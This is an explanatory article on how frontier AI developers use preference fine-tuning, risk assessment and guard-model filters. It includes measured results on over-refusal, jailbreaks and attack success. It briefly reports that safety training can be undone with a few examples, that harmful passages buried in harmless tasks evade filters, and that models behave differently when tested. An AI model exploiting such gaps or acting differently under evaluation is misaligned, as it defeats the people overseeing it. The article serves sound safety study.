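# Baseline safety measures for frontier AI models: preference fine-tuning, risk assessment and input and output filters

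## The three practices and how their effect is measured

Companies that release large generative models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use three basic practices to keep those models from doing harm. They train the model further to prefer acceptable answers, assess its risks before release, and filter both what users send and what the model writes back. The further training and the filters are safeguards, meaning measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. Developers use the risk assessment to determine which safeguards a model needs and whether they are good enough. The potential for harm is greatest with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a more capable model can do more to help someone cause harm.

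### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text using a very large body of data. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments set up this research synthesis after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

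Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Given a question about how to build a bomb, the model produces whatever is likely to come next, which might be an answer, a list of similar questions or a news story. Nothing in its training marked that question as different from one about baking bread. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an association of frontier developers, says that pretrained models may generate harmful text and may fail to follow instructions at all.

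Some developers remove dangerous material from the data before training. But the same facts about pathogens are useful for both vaccine research and weapons work, and a model can also piece together a dangerous answer from harmless sources, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Developers therefore rely mostly on fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model to change how it behaves. In the simplest form, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals, in which the model itself declines to give what the user asked for. In preference-based fine-tuning, people or an AI judge which of two answers is better. Developers often use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

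Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes surface behaviour but not underlying capabilities, and a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo it. A cleverly worded request can also get around it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent, and a universal jailbreak is a single input that works on most harmful requests in a domain. If training removed the dangerous knowledge itself, jailbreaks could extract much less and there would be much less need for filters.

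### Before any user arrives

After training a model, the developer carries out a pre-deployment risk assessment to examine what harm the model could do and whether the safeguards are enough. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) is Anthropic's account of its own assessments. The company tests whether the model keeps to its usage policy, using clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Other models grade the answers and people check the grading. For cyberattacks and for CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the company works with government and industry partners to measure how much the model would add to what an attacker could already do. It also tests for political and social bias.

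Much of this work is red teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail. Developers can change a product in response to the results. Before launching a tool that let Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Developers publish their results in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

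For the most severe harms, the Frontier Model Forum describes a procedure in which the developer first checks whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. If it has, the developer adds those safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining ("residual") risk is acceptable. A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams miss faults, particularly when they have little access or time, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested.

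### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot for a program that steals the passwords saved on someone else's computer.

The user's message goes through an input filter, a separate check that can block it. The filter may be a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, or an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal signals instead of its text and takes much less compute to run. Filters can also trigger responses other than blocking. For example, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to make malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer its reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether.

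If the input filter lets the message through, the model may still refuse. If the model starts to write the program, an output filter checks the answer and can block it, in some systems while the model is still writing. The user gets the program only if both filters and the model's training fail to stop the request.

The developer can still act afterwards by searching logs of past conversations for patterns that don't show in any single exchange, such as a harmful task that someone has split into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then searches the summaries for signs of account-level misuse. Logging raises a privacy concern, since users may not want a company to keep what they wrote.

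The last step is action on the account, which under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* can mean a warning, slowed or limited access, suspension or termination. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. These numbers are poor evidence about harm, because the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but we can't infer from this how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed.

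The whole path, including the input and output filters, exists only where the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, gets the effects of its training but can leave out everything else. With some further training, they can often remove the refusals too.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts measures of this kind into five classes, and the path above runs through only some of them:

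- Capability limitation tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering its training data.
- Behavioural alignment covers the training that teaches a model to refuse.
- Detection and intervention covers the filters and what the developer does when one of them raises an alarm.
- Access control decides who may use the model, and what the model may do on other systems.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help others to defend themselves, for instance through shared threat information or better screening of DNA orders.

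### What "baseline" means

Baseline measures are part of the minimum expected of every developer, whatever its model can do. Other measures apply only to the most dangerous models, those above a capability threshold. Company policies divide the measures into tiers. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Microsoft could release a model of low or medium risk under its ordinary responsible-AI rules, but a model rated high or critical needed further review and mitigation. Anthropic had one standard for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities and a stricter one for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. In 2025 several developers used the upper tiers, releasing new models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

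Companies disagree about which measures belong in the minimum. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, listed prompt filtering at the second of its four levels, above the "basic safeguards" of the first. The same kind of measure can also be either baseline or reserved. A general filter for abusive content is baseline, while a filter hardened against expert attackers and aimed at biological weapons is a reserved measure. Companies also follow the minimum mostly by custom. Bengio and colleagues describe AI risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write parts of it into law.

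### Measures of effect

Research on these safeguards relies mostly on four rates. The table lists them with the scores of two useless systems, one that refuses or blocks everything and one that answers and passes everything.

| Measure | What it counts | Refuses everything | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate | Share of plainly worded harmful requests that get a harmful answer | 0% | up to 100% |
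| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests, sent with a given kind of attack, that get a harmful answer | 0% | up to 100% |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks | 100% | 0% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that a filter wrongly flags | 100% | 0% |

A low harmful-response rate or a low over-refusal rate means little on its own, because a system can achieve the first by refusing every request and the second by answering every request. The trade-off is easy to see in a filter, which usually gives each text a score and blocks any text that scores above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text.

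Small false positive rates also matter more than they seem to. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked requests are then harmless, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

The attack success rate depends on who is attacking and how many tries they get. An attack that works 7% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time, if each try is independent. Two developers can therefore publish very different figures for equally robust models. None of the four rates accounts for severity. A crude insult and a usable weapon design each count as one harmful answer unless the people running the test decide otherwise.

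### The arithmetic of defence in depth

Because every safeguard fails sometimes, developers use several, so that one can stop what another misses. This approach is called defence in depth. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 90% of them, leaving 100. If a filter catches 90% of those, 10 get through, so the two safeguards together stop 99% of the harmful requests.

The multiplication assumes that the model and the filter fail independently. Suppose the filter, tested alone, still scores 90%, missing 100 of the original 1,000 requests. If these are the same 100 that the model answers, because the same wording defeats both, then all 100 get through and the filter adds no protection. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that stacking safety techniques would provide no additional protection if all of them had exactly the same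 failure modes.

Most real cases lie between independent and fully correlated failures. With two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful requests, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. That is 10 requests in 1,000 when ρ = 0 and 100 when ρ = 1. A correlation of only 0.2 gives 28, nearly three times as many as if the failures were independent. Testing the model and the filter separately cannot reveal ρ, so testers have to attack the two together.

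There are reasons to expect the layers' failures to be somewhat correlated. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, so the filter and the chatbot may well share blind spots. Chatbots are also more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, and a filter trained on similar data could be weak in the same languages. An output filter's failures are probably more independent, because the answer to a disguised question is often not disguised itself. But when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps, both filters and the model may fail to flag any single message, and log analysis may be the only layer that still works.

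Adding filters also blocks more harmless requests. Layered filters are stronger against attackers when their errors are independent, but independence also means that they wrongly flag mostly different harmless requests. Two such filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests will together block close to 2%.

### The judgment of the International AI Safety Report

The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards and risk management. It endorses layering safeguards because each current technique is flawed and a combination can protect much better than any one alone. It also reports that an attack designed to break each layer in turn can defeat several layers together. Developers' own figures on prompt injection, defined in the update as input designed to circumvent safeguards, had improved over time, but attackers with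 ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. That figure covers one family of attacks on individual models, so it does not measure how often harmful requests get through a complete system with filters and account checks.

The February 2026 edition, which covers research published before December 2025, still takes this view. Bengio and colleagues call content filters a very effective way to reduce accidental harm and misuse, but note that they need extra computing power and that some attacks defeat them. They find that attacks have become harder to carry out but still succeed at a high rate.

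Both editions express the least confidence about how the measures perform outside the laboratory. The update concludes that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain" and that experts disagree about whether they are sufficient. Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of shared metrics and partly to developers releasing new models so quickly that there is little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions. They cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their own risk management, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Much of the data that could settle the matter is in developers' logs, and the 2026 edition finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

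## Word lists, toxicity classifiers and guard models, from 2016

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds. Some users set out to provoke it, and it soon posted racist messages and Holocaust denial. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and apologised, as the BBC's *Tay* (2016) reported.

Tay learned from its conversations, so hostile users could directly change what it wrote. But people were already abusing chatbots of every kind. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which people swore almost 30 times as much at a chatbot as at another person. A public chatbot therefore needs protection even if it never learns from its users.

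The simplest protection is a list of blocked words. A developer can reject any message that contains a listed word, or set the probability of those words to zero while the model writes. Lists are easy to run and inspect, but they block harmless uses of a word, such as in a quotation or a medical question, and miss offensive text made of ordinary words. Xu and colleagues at Facebook measured the second weakness on the company's chatbot, BlenderBot. A toxicity classifier flagged 10.0% of BlenderBot's replies to Reddit threads with no word list, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another.

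### Scored toxicity

A toxicity classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled, and it scores a whole passage instead of looking for single words. One widely used classifier was Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a comment that scores 0.9 is rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but is not necessarily nastier.

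Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used Perspective API to measure how often language models generate toxic text. They scored sentences from a large collection of web pages, took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, generated 25 short continuations of each prompt. The researchers counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

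Between 44% and 60% of non-toxic prompts, depending on the model, led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. The figure for GPT-3 was 50%. The share of individual continuations that were toxic was lower. If every prompt were equally risky, a rate of 50% would mean that about 2.7% of continuations were toxic, though the true average is higher because some prompts are riskier than others. The non-toxic prompts were also less ordinary than they looked. Half of the original sentences were toxic but only 22% of the prompts were, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must have been the openings of toxic sentences.

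Even so, an input filter would have been little use here, because most of these prompts contained nothing to block. The developer has to check the output or change the model. On GPT-2, blocking a list of swearwords only lowered the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 48% to 43%. Further pretraining on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%.

### A filter around the model, or safety trained into it

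Xu and colleagues compared these two options. In the first, a classifier checked the user's message and BlenderBot's draft reply. If it flagged either one, the chatbot changed the subject to a randomly chosen harmless topic. In the second, the researchers ran the classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged a message, they replaced the original reply with a change of subject. They then trained the chatbot on the altered conversations, so the finished chatbot needed no filter.

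For the test, crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. The researchers set aside 180 of these conversations, had each version of BlenderBot write the next reply, and asked three people to judge it. They also counted how often each version changed the subject in ordinary conversation.

| Safeguard on BlenderBot | Acceptable replies under provocation | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
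|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not applicable |
| Filter: earlier classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Filter: improved classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Filter: classifier also trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |
| Trained in by fine-tuning, using the improved classifier | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained in by fine-tuning, using a classifier with extra machine-labelled data | 78.3% | 0.5% |
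| Trained in from the start of pretraining | 68.3% | 0.0% |

The improved classifier did better as a filter (87.2%) than as a source of training data (75.6%), so the model learned only part of the classifier's ability to recognise offensive text. Human raters found none of the protected versions significantly less engaging than plain BlenderBot.

The 94.4% is probably too high. The researchers trained the classifier behind it on conversations they had collected in the same way as the test conversations. The test conversations were also fixed in advance, so nobody was adjusting their provocations to get past the filter.

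Training safety into the model also made the model itself over-refuse, an early case of this problem that the table doesn't show. On Reddit threads, which contain more hostile language than ordinary chat, the version fine-tuned with the improved classifier changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies, and the version trained from the start did so in 97.2%. A toxicity classifier flagged only 16.5% of people's replies to the same threads.

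### Errors against minority groups

Classifiers also make some kinds of mistake much more often than others. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried several ways to make a language model at DeepMind less toxic. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, filtered its output with a second classifier, and steered its internal signals away from toxicity as it wrote. On the RealToxicityPrompts test, combinations of these methods reduced the share of non-toxic prompts that led to a toxic continuation from 44% to 1%. Human raters agreed that the models had become less toxic.

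When a strongly filtered model still produced text that scored above 0.75 for toxicity, the raters usually found nothing toxic in it. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Such words are common in the abusive comments used to train toxicity classifiers, so the classifiers score the word itself as toxic. False positives also make up a larger share of high-scoring text as toxic text becomes rarer.

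Filtering the training data made the model worse at handling text about these groups, even when the text was friendly. Welbl and colleagues measured this by the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents, and loss rose for every kind of text. It rose more for text about actresses than about male actors, although the two had been almost equal before filtering. It also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. The result for tweets agreed with *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), which tested detoxified models on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities or used African-American English.

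An output filter can do the same damage with little effect on the loss, the standard measure of a model's quality. Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering raises the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by at most −ln(ε)/n, where ε is the lowest share of texts that the filter accepts and n is the length of the text in tokens. For a filter that accepts as few as 1% of texts, and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046, compared with a loss of about 2.4 for the unfiltered model. A filter could therefore reject every text about actresses and barely change the loss. To find such bias, a developer has to test the filter on text about each group.

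### How OpenAI built its moderation classifier

By 2022 OpenAI was offering developers a classifier for checking text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company built it.

They first defined five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The classifier gave a separate score for each, and three more for especially severe content: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens violence, and extremely graphic violence. The definitions also covered what to allow, such as sex education or quoting hate speech to comment on it.

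Vague instructions led labellers to rely on their own judgment, so the team held regular sessions on difficult cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Because nearly all text is harmless, a labeller who marked everything as safe would agree with the auditor almost every time. For each category, the auditors therefore checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the current classifier scored above 50%. To find remaining mistakes, the team split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to check the labels in the other. They audited a sample of the disagreements, and if more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, they sent all the disagreements back for relabelling.

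The hardest problem was finding enough harmful examples. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained threatening hate. A labeller reading prompts at random would go through about 2,500 to find one about self-harm, and almost 5,900 to find one with threatening hate. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose what people label next:

1. The classifier scores a large random batch of real traffic, with personal details masked.
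2. The team selects some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. People label the selected texts.
4. The team retrains the classifier on the enlarged data and starts again.

About 40% of the texts chosen in this way turned out to be harmful in some category, against 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

Some categories were still short of examples, so the team had GPT-3 write more. They also used artificial examples to correct false associations. An early version of the classifier gave the phrase "black women" a high hate score. The team wrote templates for insulting sentences and filled in either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, so that the classifier would learn not to treat the word "black" itself as hateful. But adding a lot of machine-written text without checking its labels made the classifier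 worse.

The team measured progress by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes how well a classifier finds harmful items without raising false alarms, across all cut-offs. A perfect score is 1. The results below are for real OpenAI traffic.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| Plus 69,000 artificial examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
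| Plus 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 |

Labelled examples from the product's own users made by far the largest difference, but a company can collect them only once people are using the product. The data also reflected who those users were, with only about 5% of the training examples in languages other than English. Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages.

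### Rare harm and false alarms

When harm is this rare, false alarms are an even bigger problem than in the earlier example, where one request in 1,000 was harmful. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful messages with a false positive rate of 1%. A million messages include 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so fewer than 1% of the messages it flags are harmful.

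In general, let π be the share of messages that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With OpenAI's figures for user prompts, 3.7% of the same hypothetical filter's alarms would be correct for self-harm and 1.6% for threatening hate. A higher catch rate would barely raise this share. If the filter in the first example caught all 100 harmful messages, still only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. To make half of the alarms correct, the developer would have to reduce the false positive rate to about one in 10,500.

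Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain a much higher share of harmful items than real traffic does. Researchers often report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. The imaginary filter has an F1 of about 97 on a test set that is half harmful, but below 2 on the million messages.

A second check on flagged messages can remove many of the false alarms. If a second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm 90 of the 95 true alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. If the filters shared some mistakes, the improvement would be smaller.

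### Llama Guard

OpenAI's classifier had its policy built in. A developer who wanted different rules, say for a children's tutor or an addiction service, could change the cut-offs but not the definitions. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, made the policy part of the prompt instead. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to work as a guard model. Each time it runs, its prompt contains:

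- the policy, as a numbered list of categories with a description of what each one allows and forbids
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's
- the conversation
- the format for the answer.

Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories that the text violates. The probability it assigns to the first word serves as a score, so the developer can still choose a cut-off.

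Meta's researchers separated judgments of questions from judgments of answers because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The question is safe, but the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

The training set had only 13,997 prompts and answers. The prompts came from a collection released by Anthropic, a Llama model wrote the answers, and Meta's own red team labelled both. Criminal planning was the subject of 3,915 prompts, and suicide or self-harm of only 89. To teach the model to follow whatever policy it was given, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe". A request for illegal drugs then counts as a violation only if the policy mentions drugs.

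Llama Guard matched or beat existing moderation tools on two outside test sets, one from OpenAI and one made from real conversations with a chatbot. Inan and colleagues gave it each test set's categories in the prompt. Meta released the model's weights, so developers could run it themselves and train it further.

### Guard models in 2025 and 2026

Running a model with 7 billion parameters over every message and every answer takes a lot of computation, and many later guard models were larger still. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) shows that guard models can be much smaller, with a model of 0.3 billion parameters. It reads the text alongside a list of possible labels and scores all the labels at once, whereas most guard models generate their verdicts one token at a time. Its average F1 on five sets of prompts was 87.7, against 89.4 for the best of six larger guard models.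 Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 82.5, and Google's ShieldGemma, with 27 billion, scored 69.6. GLiGuard also processed up to 16 times as much text in the same time.

These scores partly measure whether a guard model's policy matches the policy behind the test. GLiGuard had some advantage because its training data and one of the five test sets came from the same project. Even so, it seems clear that size did not limit the larger models' scores.

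Most such tests are in English and cover harms that people recognise almost anywhere. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on prompts in seven Southeast Asian languages and on matching English versions. For general harms, the average AUPRC (here on a scale of 100) was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages. The models did much worse on requests for content that might offend against local customs or taboos. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 93.9 on general prompts in English, 56.7 on these cultural requests in English and 47.4 on the same requests in local languages, so most of the fall occurred without any change of language.

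Local annotators often disagreed about whether the cultural requests were safe, for example over criticism of Thailand's royal family. The researchers counted disputed prompts as safe, which left fewer harmful ones, and AUPRC tends to be lower when harmful items are rarer. The drop in scores therefore exaggerates how much the guard models missed, though this labeling probably does not explain the whole drop.

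Guard models also miss harmful text when it is only part of the input. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined 1,357 harmful passages with nine harmless tasks, such as translating or summarizing. When the task was translation, the nine chatbots they tested gave a harmful response about half the time. They also tested four external safeguards, whose detection rates fell by at least 25 percentage points when longer harmless text surrounded the harmful passage.

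Chu and colleagues argue that a chatbot should stop when it meets such material, as a professional translator would. That seems too strict as a general rule, because journalists, moderators and police officers have good reasons to translate an extremist pamphlet. But a developer who wants to block this material can't rely on a filter just because it works well on short, direct requests.

All of these results come from testing particular inputs, and a filter that passes every test may still fail on the next message. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for a mathematical guarantee instead. They trained three toxicity classifiers and ran 10,000 toxic texts through each. Just before scoring a text, a classifier represents it as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers drew boxes around the points for the toxic texts and calculated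 the lowest toxicity score anywhere inside them. For all three classifiers, that score was below the cut-off, so the boxes contained points that the classifier would label harmless.

This proves that the guarantee fails, but it is weaker evidence about actual messages, because a box with hundreds or thousands of dimensions is mostly empty space and the researchers could not turn the points they found back into text. A second method gave a more useful comparison by estimating where toxic texts are likely to lie. At the best cut-off, its estimated coverage was 90% for one classifier, 80% for another and 55% for the third.

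### Blocking the question or checking the answer

An input filter judges a request before the model answers it. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that this is the root cause of over-refusal by filters. The model might have answered a risky request harmlessly, with a refusal, a warning or legal advice, but the filter blocks the request anyway. Their alternative, for models that handle both images and text, is a kind of activation probe that predicts whether the answer will be harmful. They report that it was as safe as existing filters and refused far fewer harmless requests.

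Jev, a commercial filter from TypeSafe, is a model that returns a probability for a judgment the developer specifies, such as whether a request is harmful. It became available to early users in September 2026. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence on Jev, TypeSafe has not disclosed the model's architecture or training data. The company charges about four cents per million input tokens and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds.

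In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They used 720 harmful requests and 250 safe ones from XSTest, a test whose safe requests resemble harmful ones, and compared several ways of using Jev's score.

| Use of Jev | Harmful requests answered | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
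| Block requests that score 0.5 or more | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Block requests that score 0.9 or more | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| The same, and check the answers to requests that score from 0.3 to 0.9 | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |

With the cut-off at 0.5, Jev blocked nearly all the harmful requests, but it also blocked safe questions such as "What is suicide?" and how best to choke an opponent in judo. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 let through 30 more harmful requests and 23 more safe ones.

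Checking the answers made surprisingly little difference, stopping seven more answers to harmful requests but also six more to safe ones. Jev judged each answer without the question that had prompted it, which may have made the task harder. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose the best settings for each approach, checking answers worked modestly better than a single well-chosen cut-off, but it did not do so consistently on requests they had set aside.

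A response counted as "answered" if it contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases and Jev had not blocked it. A researcher checked a sample of 40 answers that the unfiltered model gave to harmful requests and found that 34 were harmful, which suggests that the true rate of harmful answers without the filter was nearer 62% than 73.2%. The 10.8% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because XSTest deliberately uses safe requests that look dangerous. The Qwen model by itself refused or gave no answer to only about a quarter of the harmful requests. A model that refused more reliably would have left much less for the filter to catch.

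## Fine-tuning on human and AI preferences, from 2017

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mainly through preference-based fine-tuning, a method that grew out of work on simulated robots and video games.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Someone has to write a formula for the reward, which is easy for a game with a score and hard for a task such as scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people define the goal by comparing examples. Their system ran three processes side by side:

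1. The program acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its scores serve as the program's reward.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Each comparison took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the programs did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as programs that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward formula, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

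When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, so the program improved only at that part, a kind of failure that later recurred in chatbots. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the program learns.

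### InstructGPT's three stages

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, which often failed to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

In the first stage, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The data set had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors.

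In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts produced a large number of comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on them. Let r be its score for an answer. For each pair, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen answer. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the reward model had the two scores the wrong way round, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, so training would change the reward model much more.

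The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means that an answer is probably better than one that scores 0.5, not that it is acceptable. If every answer to a prompt is harmful, one of them still ranks first.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, which gives the whole method its usual name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT wrote answers to another 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. No person labelled anything at this stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, training tries to maximise the average of

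r(x, y) − β log[p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)].

Here p is the model's current probability of writing the answer, p₀ is its probability before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has become ten times as likely to write an answer, the penalty is 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

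The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. It also keeps the answers varied, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Without the penalty, a model could give everyone the same high-scoring answer.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this decline by mixing in some ordinary pretraining, which worked better than raising β. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

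### Better at following instructions, including harmful ones

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should have used only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

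On RealToxicityPrompts, a test that Gehman and colleagues built from web text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes.

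InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, and according to Ouyang and colleagues, it followed them in most cases even if the result could cause harm in the real world. This was because OpenAI had the contractors who labelled the training data put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm, which gave the reward model little tendency to favour refusals. The contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. For GPT-4, OpenAI added training against complying with harmful requests, and published figures from before and after that training.

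### Separate data for help and harm

Anthropic trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness together. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons collected from crowdworkers, who saw two possible answers at each turn of a conversation. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any task they liked and chose the better answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers then treated as the rejected answer. The initial collection had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

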